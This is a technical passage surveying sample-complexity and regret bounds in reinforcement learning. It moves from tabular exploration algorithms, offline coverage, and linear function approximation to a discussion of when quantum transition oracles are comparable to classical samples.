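In 1998, Kearns and Singh introduced E³, the first algorithm of this family with a polynomial guarantee. It marks a state as "known" once the learner has visited it often enough, and explicitly chooses between earning reward in the known states and heading for an unknown one. R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, avoids this choice by treating every insufficiently tried state-action pair as if it led to the maximum reward, so a single plan covers both exploring and earning.

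Later algorithms replaced the threshold between known and unknown with a margin that shrinks gradually. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, considers all transition models compatible with the data and plans with the most favourable one. Belomestny and colleagues prove a regret bound of about √(S²AH⁴K) for an episodic version. The bound has an extra factor of √S compared with UCBVI's because the margin has to cover the whole distribution over next states, while UCBVI's bonus only has to cover the error in one average.

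UCBVI was the first algorithm to reach √(SAH³K), but only once K exceeds about S³AH³, which is 10¹⁴ episodes when S = A = H = 100. Until then, a second term that does not grow with K, S²AH³, dominates its bound. For UCB-Advantage, a later method that does not estimate a transition model, the corresponding threshold is S⁶A⁴H²⁷, or 10⁷⁴ episodes for the same values.

These thresholds arise because, as in the simulator setting, the estimated probabilities and values depend on the same data. Earlier proofs replaced the estimated values with the true optimal ones, which is inaccurate early on, when the estimates are poor.

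*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the threshold with an algorithm that updates its estimates less often. It re-estimates the probabilities for a state, action and step only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, and it uses only the newer half of the data. Each estimate then changes at most log₂K times, so there are few enough possible update schedules for the proof to cover them all at once. For every K, the regret is at most the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, up to logarithmic factors. The HK bound is trivial because no episode can lose more than H.

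The result settles how regret grows, but its logarithmic factors are large. The full bound multiplies SAH³K by the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ). With S = A = H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below HK and becomes useful only after about 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, even if the unspecified constant is 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the same algorithm does better in easier environments. If nothing in the environment is random, the regret stays near SAH², up to logarithmic factors, however long learning continues. For the 30-step lock, SAH² is about 56,000.

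A learner that can also use a simulator occasionally does not need optimism. In the algorithm of Ambainis and colleagues, the learner computes a near-optimal policy from simulator samples and then follows it.

### Why regret grows like √K

If one action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and another with probability ½ + Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² trials. When Δ = 1/√K, all K episodes are barely enough, so the learner uses the wrong action in a constant fraction of them and loses about K · Δ = √K in expected reward. A larger gap would be easier to detect, and with a smaller one each wrong choice would lose less reward.

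Darwiche Domingues and colleagues extend this argument to environments with many states. In their construction, the learner begins in a waiting state, which it can leave at any of about H/3 steps. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and chooses an action there. With probability ½ the action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step late in the episode, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives no reward. One combination of step, leaf and action, unknown to the learner, raises the probability of reaching the good state to ½ + Δ.

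There are about SAH combinations, so the learner can try each only about K/(SAH) times, too few to detect a Δ of √(SAH/K). A learner that misses the right combination loses about HΔ of reward per episode, so the total regret is about HK · √(SAH/K) = √(SAH³K). The full proof gives this expression divided by about 118 when K is at least SAH. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the moment of leaving no longer matters, so the number of combinations falls to about SA and the bound to √(SAH²K).

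These bounds apply to classical samples. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Quantum Reinforcement Learning with Logarithmic Worst-Case Regret*, Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2023) claim that a quantum learner's regret can grow much more slowly.

### Converting regret into samples

A regret bound also limits the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. If the total regret after K episodes is √(SAH³K), the average loss per episode is √(SAH³/K). This falls to ε when K = SAH³/ε². If the learner then outputs one of its past policies at random, the expected loss of that policy is ε.

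By Markov's inequality, a single past policy chosen at random loses more than 3ε with probability at most one third. The learner can reduce this risk by drawing several past policies and testing each for about H²/ε² episodes, a small number compared with SAH³/ε².

For S = A = H = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹² episodes, or 10¹⁴ transitions. UCBVI's second term adds S²AH³/ε episodes, which is 10¹³ here, more than the main term. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues avoids this term and needs SAH⁴/ε² transitions. This matches the best possible count for a simulator when transition probabilities depend on the step, so having to explore does not change the worst-case rate. The guarantee applies to the average over starting states, as is usual for live learning.

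Converting in the other direction is less efficient. A learner could use SAH³/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy and then follow it for the rest of the K episodes. It may lose up to H reward per episode while searching and up to ε per episode afterward, for a total loss of up to SAH⁴/ε² + εK. Even with the best choice of ε, this bound grows as K^(2/3). For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000.

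Published bounds are easy to misread because some papers count episodes and others count steps, and some let transition probabilities depend on the step. The best worst-case rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Quantity | Same transitions at every step | Step-dependent transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after K episodes | √(SAH²K) | √(SAH³K) |
| The same regret after T = KH steps | √(SAHT) | √(SAH²T) |
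| Episodes for an ε-optimal policy | SAH²/ε² | SAH³/ε² |
| Transitions for an ε-optimal policy | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁴/ε² |

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues give √(H²SAT) as a bound for fixed transitions, with T as the number of episodes, while Belomestny and colleagues give it for step-dependent transitions, with T as the number of steps. Their 2026 survey still gives the step-dependent rate as the best possible. In tasks without episodes, the diameter replaces H.

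### How well a log covers the best policy

To measure how well a log covers the best policy, let d∗(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on a pair, and let d(s, a) be that pair's share of the log. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the coverage coefficient

C∗ = the largest value of d∗(s, a)/d(s, a) over all pairs.

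C∗ is 1 if the log comes from the best policy and larger otherwise. For the machine that breaks with probability ½ when the operator runs it hard, the best policy is to always run it gently if it starts out working. C∗ is then 10 if gentle runs make up a tenth of the log. The log doesn't need to include the broken state, because the best policy never reaches it.

In a task with H steps, the definition compares the shares at each step separately. For a log of random play on the 30-step lock, C∗ is 2³⁰, because the best policy always reaches the last step and makes the right move there, while random play almost never does.

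Li and colleagues prove that SC∗Γ³/ε² transitions are enough for an ε-optimal policy, averaged over starting states, and that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. For H-step tasks with step-dependent transitions, the number is SC∗H⁴/ε². Their theorems use a slightly smaller coefficient, which replaces d∗ with 1/S wherever d∗ exceeds 1/S. If the log is spread evenly over all pairs, this coefficient is at most A, so the bound is SAΓ³/ε², the same as with a simulator. If the best policy made the log, about A times fewer samples are enough, because the log contains only the right actions.

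### Pessimism instead of optimism

The algorithm of Li and colleagues counts, estimates and plans much as UCBVI does, but it subtracts a penalty instead of adding a bonus. An optimistic learner that overrates an action will try it and correct the mistake. A learner with a fixed log can't do this, so it might never stop overrating an action with three lucky entries. The penalty makes the learner less likely to choose such an action.

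It also makes the estimated value a cautious one: with high probability, the policy really earns at least that much. The loss compared with the best policy is then at most about twice the penalties along the best policy's own path. In a log of N transitions, the pair that the best policy uses in state s appears at least about N · d∗(s)/C∗ times, where d∗(s) is the share of time spent in s. The penalty there is about Γ · √(C∗/(N · d∗(s))), and the best policy spends about Γ · d∗(s) discounted steps in s. Adding up over all states gives

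Γ² · √(C∗/N) · Σ √d∗(s) ≤ Γ² · √(SC∗/N).

This is at most ε when N = SC∗Γ⁴/ε², and penalties based on Bernstein's inequality reduce Γ⁴ to Γ³. The number of actions A does not appear because the best policy takes only one action in each state.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated gambling game with up to 100 bets. It did better than ordinary value iteration on the same data, especially when data were scarce. The loss shrank in proportion to N^(−0.502), close to the predicted N^(−0.5). The experiment used a penalty constant of 0.05, although the proof for such tasks requires at least 16.

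### When the log misses something

If C∗ is large but finite, a longer log helps. If the best action makes up one entry in a million, the learner may need about a million times as much data as it would with a log of the best policy. If the action never appears, C∗ is infinite and no amount of data collected the same way is enough.

The log of the operator who always ran the machine gently looks the same whether hard running breaks it with probability 0.5 or 0.1. If the probability is 0.5, gentle running is best and the log has perfect coverage. If it is 0.1, hard running is best, with a value of 1.905 against 1.8, and C∗ is infinite. No fixed policy is within 0.05 of the best in both cases, even if it chooses between hard and gentle at random, so any method that uses only the log fails at least half the time in one of the two cases. Twenty hard runs would identify the right case about 98%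 of the time.

The learner may be unable to tell whether its log is good enough. Li and colleagues give an example with K recorded episodes in which the previous policy took a certain action with probability only 1/K. C∗ is K if that action is the best one and close to 1 otherwise. With probability about 37%, the action never appears in the log, and the learner then cannot distinguish the two cases. Their algorithm runs without knowing C∗, but nobody can calculate from the log alone how much data it will need.

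## Large state spaces and the gap between bounds and practice

Every sample count so far grows with the number of states, which makes it too large to be useful when a state is an image or a text. A black-and-white screen of 20 × 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, about 10¹²⁰. The lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this growth if the states may be completely unrelated. A learner therefore has to assume that it can use its experience in one state to learn about others.

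The usual way to do this is function approximation. A known function φ turns each state-action pair into d numbers, called features, and the learner estimates values as weighted sums of these features, so it learns d weights instead of SA separate values. Whether this also reduces the number of samples needed depends on other properties of the environment.

### Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs

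Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both weighted sums of the features:

p(s′|s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′) and r(s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ.

The learner knows the features φᵢ but not the functions μᵢ or the numbers θᵢ, which may differ from step to step.

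Suppose the machine from the earlier sections has a dial that runs from x = 0 (gentle) to x = 1 (hard). Setting x earns 0.9 + 0.1x and breaks the machine with probability xp. The features can be (1−x, x, 0) for a working machine and (0, 0, 1) for a broken one. Then μ₁ gives the next-state probabilities after gentle running, μ₂ after hard running and μ₃ after a repair. Three features are enough no matter how many settings the dial has.

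They can also be enough when the number of states is huge. If the operator sees only a photograph of the machine, a known program might turn the photograph and the dial setting into three weights. The μᵢ would then be three unknown distributions over the next photograph.

Putting the definition into the Bellman equation shows why this helps:

q(s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) · [θᵢ + γ Σ μᵢ(s′) v(s′)].

The bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is a weight, and every policy's values are linear in the features. For γ = p = ½, the best policy's weights are 1.8, 1.675 and 0.9, so setting x has value 1.8 − 0.125x. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so d = SA.

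A linear mixture MDP uses features of a whole transition, including the next state. In the definition that Zhong and colleagues use,

p(s′|s, a) = Σᵢ θᵢ ψᵢ(s, a, s′),

where the learner knows ψ, and the d numbers θᵢ are unknown but the same for all states and actions. It is as if the learner had d complete models of the environment and knew that the truth was a fixed blend of them. The original machine is a blend of one model in which hard running never breaks it and one in which it always does, with weights 1−p and p.

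In a linear MDP, the learner knows the proportions in which the components μᵢ are mixed but not the components themselves. In a linear mixture MDP, the reverse is true. Neither class contains the other. In a linear mixture MDP, the learner knows the entire environment once it has learned d numbers per step. In a linear MDP, the μᵢ can have infinitely many unknown entries, but the learner doesn't need to learn them because it needs only the weights that define the value function.

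### How d replaces S in the bound

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues for linear MDPs works like UCBVI but uses regression instead of counting. At each step of the backward planning, for every past transition, it adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state, then fits weights to these sums by least squares.

The exploration bonus is β/√m, where m is the effective number of samples for the features φ in question:

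m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over past visits.

For a table, m is the number of visits plus one. With shared features, a run at one setting also raises m for other settings, but only as far as it is informative about them. After 100 runs of the machine at half speed, m is about 102 for half speed but about 2 for hard running. The runs give a good estimate of the average of the two weights but almost no information about their difference, so hard running is still worth trying.

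The regret is at most about √(d³H⁴K) after K episodes, whatever S and A are. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, reduced this to d√(H³K) for large K by giving noisy transitions less weight in the regression. That rate matches a lower bound from Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, who had already reached the same rate for mixtures. (For mixtures, Zhong and colleagues claim that a quantum learner's regret grows only logarithmically with K.)

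Averaging this regret over episodes shows that about d²H³/ε² episodes are enough to find an ε-optimal policy. For d = H = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹² episodes, the same number as for a tabular problem with 100 states and 100 actions, but the environment may have 10¹²⁰ states.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the environment is not quite linear. If the true transition probabilities are within ζ of linear ones in total variation, the regret bound of Jin and colleagues grows by a term of ζdH per step. With d = H = 100, this term exceeds 1, the largest possible reward per step, once ζ is above 1/10,000.

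### When only the values are linear

Practical systems that learn values with a neural network require a weaker assumption than a linear MDP. The network must be able to represent good values, but the transitions can have any structure. The corresponding theoretical question is whether linear values alone are enough for sample-efficient learning.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that good features are not enough for sample-efficient learning if the linear form is only approximate. This is because high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, d dimensions hold about exp(g²d/8) unit vectors whose inner products with each other are at most g in absolute value. For d = 10,000 and g = 0.13, that is more than a billion vectors.

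In the tree version of the 30-step lock, each action sequence ends at a different leaf, and one leaf gives a reward of 1. Suppose each leaf has a different one of the nearly perpendicular vectors as its features. If the weights equal the features of the rewarded leaf, the weighted sum is 1 at that leaf and within 0.13 of zero at all others. The values are therefore linear up to an error of 0.13 whichever leaf is rewarded, so knowing this does not shorten the search.

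Du and colleagues show that the required number of episodes is exponential in H when the error is about √(H/d), even if the learner knows every transition in advance, so the difficulty does not come from exploration. The number remains exponential even if a linear rule picks out the best action in every state by a clear margin.

They left open the case in which the optimal values are exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) settled it in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* by showing that, even with a simulator, the learner may need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. Each state in their construction has exponentially many actions, represented by nearly perpendicular vectors. The best action's advantage shrinks over the episode until it is exponentially small at the last step, where noise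 in the rewards hides it.

Noise is essential here, because when both transitions and rewards are deterministic, a learner can succeed with at most d mistakes, a result that Weisz and colleagues credit to Wen and Van Roy. Roughly, each mistake then gives an exact equation for the d unknown weights. The huge number of actions is less essential. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) obtains a lower bound with few actions by letting the learner build its guess of a hidden vector over several steps.

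If the best action also beats the second best by a fixed amount in every state, polynomially many samples suffice with a simulator. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that a learner that has to act in the environment can still need exponentially many. In the paper's environment, the learner can identify the special action only by choosing it, out of exponentially many, or by reaching the last step before the useful part of the episode ends. Every other action ends that part with probability at least ½, so the chance of lasting 30 steps is at most about one in a billion. A simulator lets the learner start at the last step, where the rewards are linear and it can learn the hidden weights directly from them. Having to explore therefore raises the sample count from polynomial to exponential here, although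 it leaves the worst-case rate for tables unchanged.

### The premise that is missing

Value iteration never works with the optimal values until it has finished. Along the way it updates other functions, and if the features cannot represent the results, every round adds an error that later rounds may amplify. The premise that rules this out is linear Bellman completeness. In the definition of Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, it requires that for any weights w there are weights w′ with

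Σᵢ w′ᵢ φᵢ(s, a) = the expected value of max over a′ of Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s′, a′)

for all s and a, where s′ is the random next state. If rewards are linear too, an update of a linear function is always linear, and polynomially many samples in d, H and 1/ε are enough.

Another sufficient premise is that every policy's values are linear, not only the best policy's. Weisz (2023) shows in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear* that such an environment differs from a linear MDP only through states in which all actions are about equally good under any policy. A learner that identifies these states can skip them and treat the rest as a linear MDP. Linear MDPs satisfy both premises, as *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) notes, but an MDP can satisfy both without being a linear MDP.

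| What is linear in the features | Samples with a simulator | Samples when acting in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | exponential | exponential |
| Optimal values, and the best action leads by a fixed gap | polynomial | exponential |
| Values of all policies | polynomial | polynomial |
| Rewards and all updates of linear functions | polynomial | polynomial |
| Rewards and transitions (linear MDP) | polynomial | polynomial |

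An algorithm that needs few samples can still take too long to run. Under Bellman completeness, the usual exploration bonus fails because it is not linear, and adding it produces a function that the assumption does not cover. The known alternatives search over all value functions compatible with the data, which takes too long. Mhammedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for deterministic transitions, which finds a small set of policies whose features span those of all the others. It is still unknown whether a fast algorithm exists for random transitions and many actions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) describes a similar gap between sample efficiency and computational efficiency when all policies have linear values, and also addresses it for deterministic transitions.

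### A general measure of difficulty

Each of these premises came with its own proof. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, that applies to any class of environments. The version that suits sample complexity comes from *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023).

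The learner knows a class of environments that includes the true one. A reference environment N serves as a guess at the truth. For another environment M, let D²(π) be the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of trajectories that policy π produces in M and in N. This is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible trajectories, where P and Q are a trajectory's probabilities in M and N. The larger D²(π) is, the better one episode with π distinguishes M from N.

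The coefficient is the value of a game between a learner and an opponent. The learner chooses two distributions over policies, one for its experiments and one for drawing its final policy. The opponent then chooses an environment M from the class to maximise the reward the final policy loses in M compared with the best policy for M. D² must average at most ρ² over the experiments. We write dec(ρ) for the expected loss when both play optimally and N is the least favourable reference, which may be a blend of environments in the class.

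Foster, Golowich and Han prove that, up to logarithmic factors, any learner with K episodes has an expected loss of at least about dec(1/√K) for some member of the class. If the class has n members, one algorithm keeps the loss below about dec(√(log n/K)).

A one-step task with A actions illustrates this. In N every action gives reward 1 with probability ½, and in each alternative one action does so with probability ½ + Δ. Trying that action gives D² ≈ Δ², and trying any other gives zero. The learner does best by spreading its trials evenly over the actions, which makes the average D² about Δ²/A. The opponent can therefore set Δ as high as ρ√A, and the final policy will usually miss the better action and lose about that much. With ρ = 1/√K the loss is √(A/K), so reaching ε takes A/ε² trials, the familiar count for A coins. If every trial showed the rewards of all actions, D² would be about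 Δ² each time and the factor A would disappear.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues also use the coefficient to recover an exponential lower bound, of order 2^d, for linear optimal values. For linear MDPs, their lower bound is only √(dK), while the true rate is d√K, up to factors of H. The coefficient is therefore better for separating feasible problems from infeasible ones than for finding exact exponents. Older measures, such as the Bellman-eluder dimension, give conditions sufficient for learning but not known to be necessary.

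The upper and lower bounds still differ by log n, which comes from having to identify the environment within the class. For 10¹⁰⁰ candidate environments and a coefficient proportional to ρ, this gap is a factor of about 230 in the number of episodes. The algorithm must also solve a version of the game as it learns, which may be computationally infeasible.

### Worst-case counts and measured ones

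Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared such bounds with the number of samples that real algorithms used. They computed complete transition tables for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks had up to tens of millions of states and lasted 10 to 200 steps; some were cut short to keep the tables manageable. The researchers then ran PPO and DQN, two standard algorithms that use neural networks and explore at random, for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

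Without any structure, a learner may have to try about half of all A^H action sequences. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, that would take about 10²⁵ steps, whereas PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues start their explanation with each action's value under a policy that acts completely at random. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest such value is optimal. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

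They turned this observation into a simple algorithm. At each step of the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions, continues each with random play m times, and fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. This takes H²Aᵏm steps in total, or H²A^L with L = k + log_A m. They call the smallest workable L the effective horizon, which is unrelated to Γ. For a lock that gives a reward only when every action is right, L is close to H. If each right action adds to the reward, L is small even when the environment gives the whole sum at the end, so the lock is hard because it gives no partial credit, not because its reward is delayed.

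| Count | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Typical factor between the count and PPO's steps |
|---|---|---|
| All action sequences, H·A^H/2 | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Systematic exploration of a table, SAH | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon, H²A^L | 0.81 | 31 |
| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The bound for systematic exploration is surprisingly close in size, but it hardly predicts which tasks are harder. The effective horizon ranks tasks by difficulty about as well as DQN's results do, but it can still be far off for a single task. For Freeway, L is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps, over a hundred times what PPO needed.

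In other tests, which added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in sample use was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Computing L also requires the full transition table. The theory covers only deterministic tasks and leaves out generalization between similar states, which is the reason for using features or neural networks.

The effective horizon accounts for the policy the learner starts with, because a trained policy can replace random play. On the 30-step lock, a policy that picks the right action at each step with probability 0.9 opens it in about one episode in 24, compared with one in a billion for random play. A worst-case bound that depends only on S, A and H is the same in both cases.

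These results support a common objection to worst-case theory, that it describes environments nobody wants to solve. One reply is that the hard cases show which assumptions a guarantee needs. Du and colleagues add that their examples are not unusual, since almost any choice of features fits some hard environment of the same kind. This means that good features alone do not rule out a hard environment, but it does not make it likely that a real task rewards only one sequence in a billion.

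Another response is to prove tighter bounds for easier tasks. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that the algorithm of Jin and colleagues has a regret of at most about d³H⁵/gap, times a logarithm of the number of steps, if the best action is always better than the others by at least a fixed gap. A classical learner can thus achieve logarithmic regret outside the worst case. But for d = H = 100 and a gap of 0.1, this bound falls below d√(H³K) only after more than 10²⁴ episodes.

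The objection matters most when someone compares two kinds of learner only by their worst-case counts. If a quantum learner needed only the square root of the 10²⁵ steps for Freeway, it would still use over a million times as many steps as PPO did.

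## Quantum access to an environment

Sample complexity measures a classical learner by the number of samples it takes, and the quantum equivalent is the number of times a learner uses the transition oracle. Comparing the two numbers makes sense only if using the oracle once requires about as many resources as taking one sample, which depends on where the oracle comes from.

### The transition oracle

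Wang and colleagues define the transition oracle as a reversible operation G that acts on every state s and action a as follows:

G: |s⟩|a⟩|0⟩|0⟩ → |s⟩|a⟩ Σ √p(s′|s, a) |s′⟩|ψ(s′, s, a)⟩,

where the sum runs over next states s′. The first two registers (groups of qubits) hold the state and action and do not change. The third receives the next state. The fourth is a leftover register, which may end up in any state ψ that depends on s, a and s′. Coherent access means that the learner can apply G and its inverse G† to any superposition of states and actions without measuring. Each use of G or G† counts as one query.

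The leftover register has a simple origin when the environment is a program. Suppose a program simulates hard running of the machine with p = ¼ by drawing two random bits and breaking the machine if both are 1. The quantum version starts with an equal superposition of the four possible bit strings and computes the next state from them:

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)|working⟩ + ½|11⟩|broken⟩.

The three strings for "working" together have an amplitude of √¾, and the one for "broken" has √¼, as the definition requires. The leftover register holds the random bits.

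Those bits are also a record of the outcome, since 11 always occurs with "broken". If the learner has no access to them, the next-state register behaves exactly like an ordinary random bit, and nothing done to it alone can produce interference. The learner therefore needs access to the leftover register too, so that G† can erase the record. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) uses an oracle with no leftover register, which is a stronger assumption because a program that draws random bits normally leaves them behind.

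### Samples, stored states and tables

By measuring the output of each query, a quantum learner can imitate any classical one at a cost of one query per sample.

A stored copy of the output state is less useful than a query. The learner can no longer change the state and action it belongs to, and having the copy does not provide G†. Copies also carry little information. The coin states for p = 0.50 and p = 0.51 have an overlap of 0.99995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perfectly distinguishable. The overlaps of separate copies multiply, so 10,000 copies still have an overlap of 0.61. Telling the two coins apart reliably takes tens of thousands of copies, about as many as ordinary coin flips. (Whether stored states can replace queries is in dispute for the live-learning algorithms of Zhong and colleagues.)

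Applying G without its inverse G† is not enough either, at least for general operations. Quantum mean estimation relies on amplitude estimation, which takes about 1/ε uses to estimate an amplitude to within ε when the inverse is available. *Amplitude amplification and estimation require inverses* (Tang and Wright, 2025) proves that without the inverse, the number of uses is at least of the order of 1/ε² or d, whichever is smaller, where d is the dimension of the operation (2ⁿ for n qubits). For ε = 0.001 and an operation on 20 qubits, this means about a million uses instead of a thousand. A learner can construct the inverse from about d² forward uses, but this helps only when d is small.

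A full table of probabilities is a much stronger resource than the transition oracle. *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes an oracle that returns the numbers defining the MDP as strings of q bits. For the machine, one query to this oracle gives p = ¼ directly, whereas a learner with the transition oracle has to estimate it. Query counts for the two oracles are not comparable, because a learner with the table only has to calculate.

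### The source-code argument

Wang and colleagues justify comparing queries with samples in four steps:

1. The environment is a program.
2. The learner has its source code.
3. Any classical circuit of N gates can be converted into a quantum circuit of O(N) gates that works on superpositions.
4. A quantum call therefore costs about as much as a classical one.

The third step is a theorem, based on a method that Charles Bennett published in 1973. A randomised program is a deterministic circuit with random bits as an extra input. Its gates usually lose information. For example, a NAND gate outputs 0 if both input bits are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, so an output of 1 does not determine the inputs. The Toffoli gate is reversible. It acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 1, it ends up as the NAND of the other two, which the gate leaves unchanged.

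Each gate replaced in this way requires one extra bit. The circuit then copies its result and runs backwards, which resets the extra bits to zero. For a circuit of a million NAND gates, Wang and colleagues give an upper limit of two million Toffoli gates, two million NOT gates and a million extra bits. One more quantum gate per random bit creates the superposition of all random strings. Running all the gates in reverse order gives G†.

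Real simulators need some redesign before this conversion. *Coherent Rollout Oracles for Finite-Horizon Sequential Decision Problems* (Shukla, 2026) shows this for programs that choose random legal moves. A classical program can draw moves until it finds a legal one. In a superposition of game positions, each position may need a different number of draws, and checking the result by measurement would destroy the superposition. Shukla's circuit instead takes a number r and returns the r-th legal move, or a "no move" marker if there are fewer than r legal moves.

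When three of eight possible moves are legal, 13 of the 16 possible values of r lead to "no move". The converted program's random policy therefore differs from one that picks evenly among the legal moves. Shukla built such circuits for an epidemic model and a placement game, and they matched the classical simulation branch by branch in every case tested.

The overhead of the conversion can also cancel the speedup. *Rate-Optimal Quantum Discrete Simulation Optimization* (2026) applies the source-code argument to simulators such as queueing models, but states only that the conversion has "at most polynomial overhead". Suppose a simulator has a million gates and a quantum algorithm reduces the number of calls from 10⁸ to 10⁴. If the conversion multiplies the number of gates by four, most of the saving remains. If it squares the number, each call needs a million times as many gates, and the quantum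 algorithm uses more gates in total than the classical one. Quantum gates are also far slower than classical ones, so equal gate counts would not mean equal running times.

The second step, access to the code, is essential. Compiled machine code is enough if the learner can convert it and run it on its own quantum computer. The learner can't get quantum access to a game on another company's server, because the server accepts and returns only classical data.

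Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel (2016), in *Quantum-enhanced machine learning*, prove that with such a classical interface a quantum learner cannot need fewer interactions than the best classical learner. A classical learner can keep a description of the quantum learner's internal state, calculate how it changes, and choose the same actions with the same probabilities. This may take exponentially more memory and computing time than the quantum learner uses, but no additional interactions.

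### Reading the code instead of running it

A learner that has the program's source code can analyse it as well as run it. In the two-bit program above, for example, the code shows that p = ¼. The classical lower bound of SAΓ³/ε² applies only to learners that learn about the simulator only by calling it, so a classical learner that analyses the code might need far fewer calls or none. The quantum savings have not been proven relative to such a learner.

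Computing a transition probability from a program that simulates the environment can be intractable. The probability p(s′|s, a) is the fraction of random strings for which the program outputs s′, and with 100 random bits there are about 10³⁰ strings. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero means deciding whether any input makes a circuit produce a given output. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and has no known efficient general solution. But drawing a sample takes only one run of the program.

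This reply is about the hardest programs. Many simulators are easier to analyse because their code contains the probabilities of a single step as constants. The reply is more convincing when one step of the MDP summarises a long simulation, such as a day of traffic with thousands of random events. Sampling may then be the only practical method for a classical learner, which makes the comparison with quantum queries reasonable.

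### A game, a patient and a log

A video game with available code meets all the conditions for coherent access, but this does not guarantee a large quantum speedup. If the game has no randomness, as in the Atari tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues, one classical sample is enough to learn everything about a state-action pair. Quantum mean estimation then gives no advantage, so any speedup has to come from searching among actions or states.

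Nobody can give a patient a superposition of two drugs or undo a treatment exactly, and the doctor receives only classical observations. The theorem on classical interfaces therefore applies, so a trial that uses a quantum computer needs at least as many patients as one that uses the best classical method. The same limit applies to a robot learning in a warehouse. As Dunjko and colleagues point out, the robot can still build an internal model of its surroundings and use a quantum computer to plan with it. This speeds up the planning, but the data the robot has collected still limit the model's accuracy.

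A log file is a less obvious case, because a learner can load it into QRAM and then read its entries in superposition. Suppose the log has n entries for a state-action pair, and entry j records the next state s′ⱼ. A query can prepare

(1/√n) Σⱼ |j⟩|s′ⱼ⟩.

This has the form of a transition oracle's output, with the entry number j in the leftover register. But the squared amplitude of each next state equals its recorded frequency, not its true probability.

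For example, suppose that p = ¼ and the machine broke down in 30 of 100 recorded hard runs. An error of this size is quite likely, since the standard error is about 0.043. With more queries to the log, a quantum estimate approaches 0.30 rather than the true value of 0.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 190,000 recorded runs, whether a classical or a quantum computer analyses them. Loading the log also doesn't improve its coverage of states and actions.

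Loading the log may not even save computing time. Buchholz, Kübler and Schölkopf (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits and Quantum Channel Oracles*, argue that storing collected rewards in QRAM will always take longer than averaging them classically. A quantum learner can benefit when the stored data define the problem. In empirical risk minimisation, for example, the task is to find which of many candidate functions makes the fewest errors on a given data set. The error frequency on the recorded data is then exactly the quantity to be minimised, and a quantum learner can reduce the number of function evaluations.

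### When the learner cannot control the randomness

Some environments might accept a superposition of actions even though the learner cannot access their internal randomness. Buchholz and colleagues study this case for the multi-armed bandit, which has one state and A actions. Action i gives a reward of 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the learner must identify the best action. If Δᵢ is the gap between the highest probability and pᵢ, a classical learner needs about 1/Δᵢ² trials to rule out action i, and about Σ 1/Δᵢ² in total.

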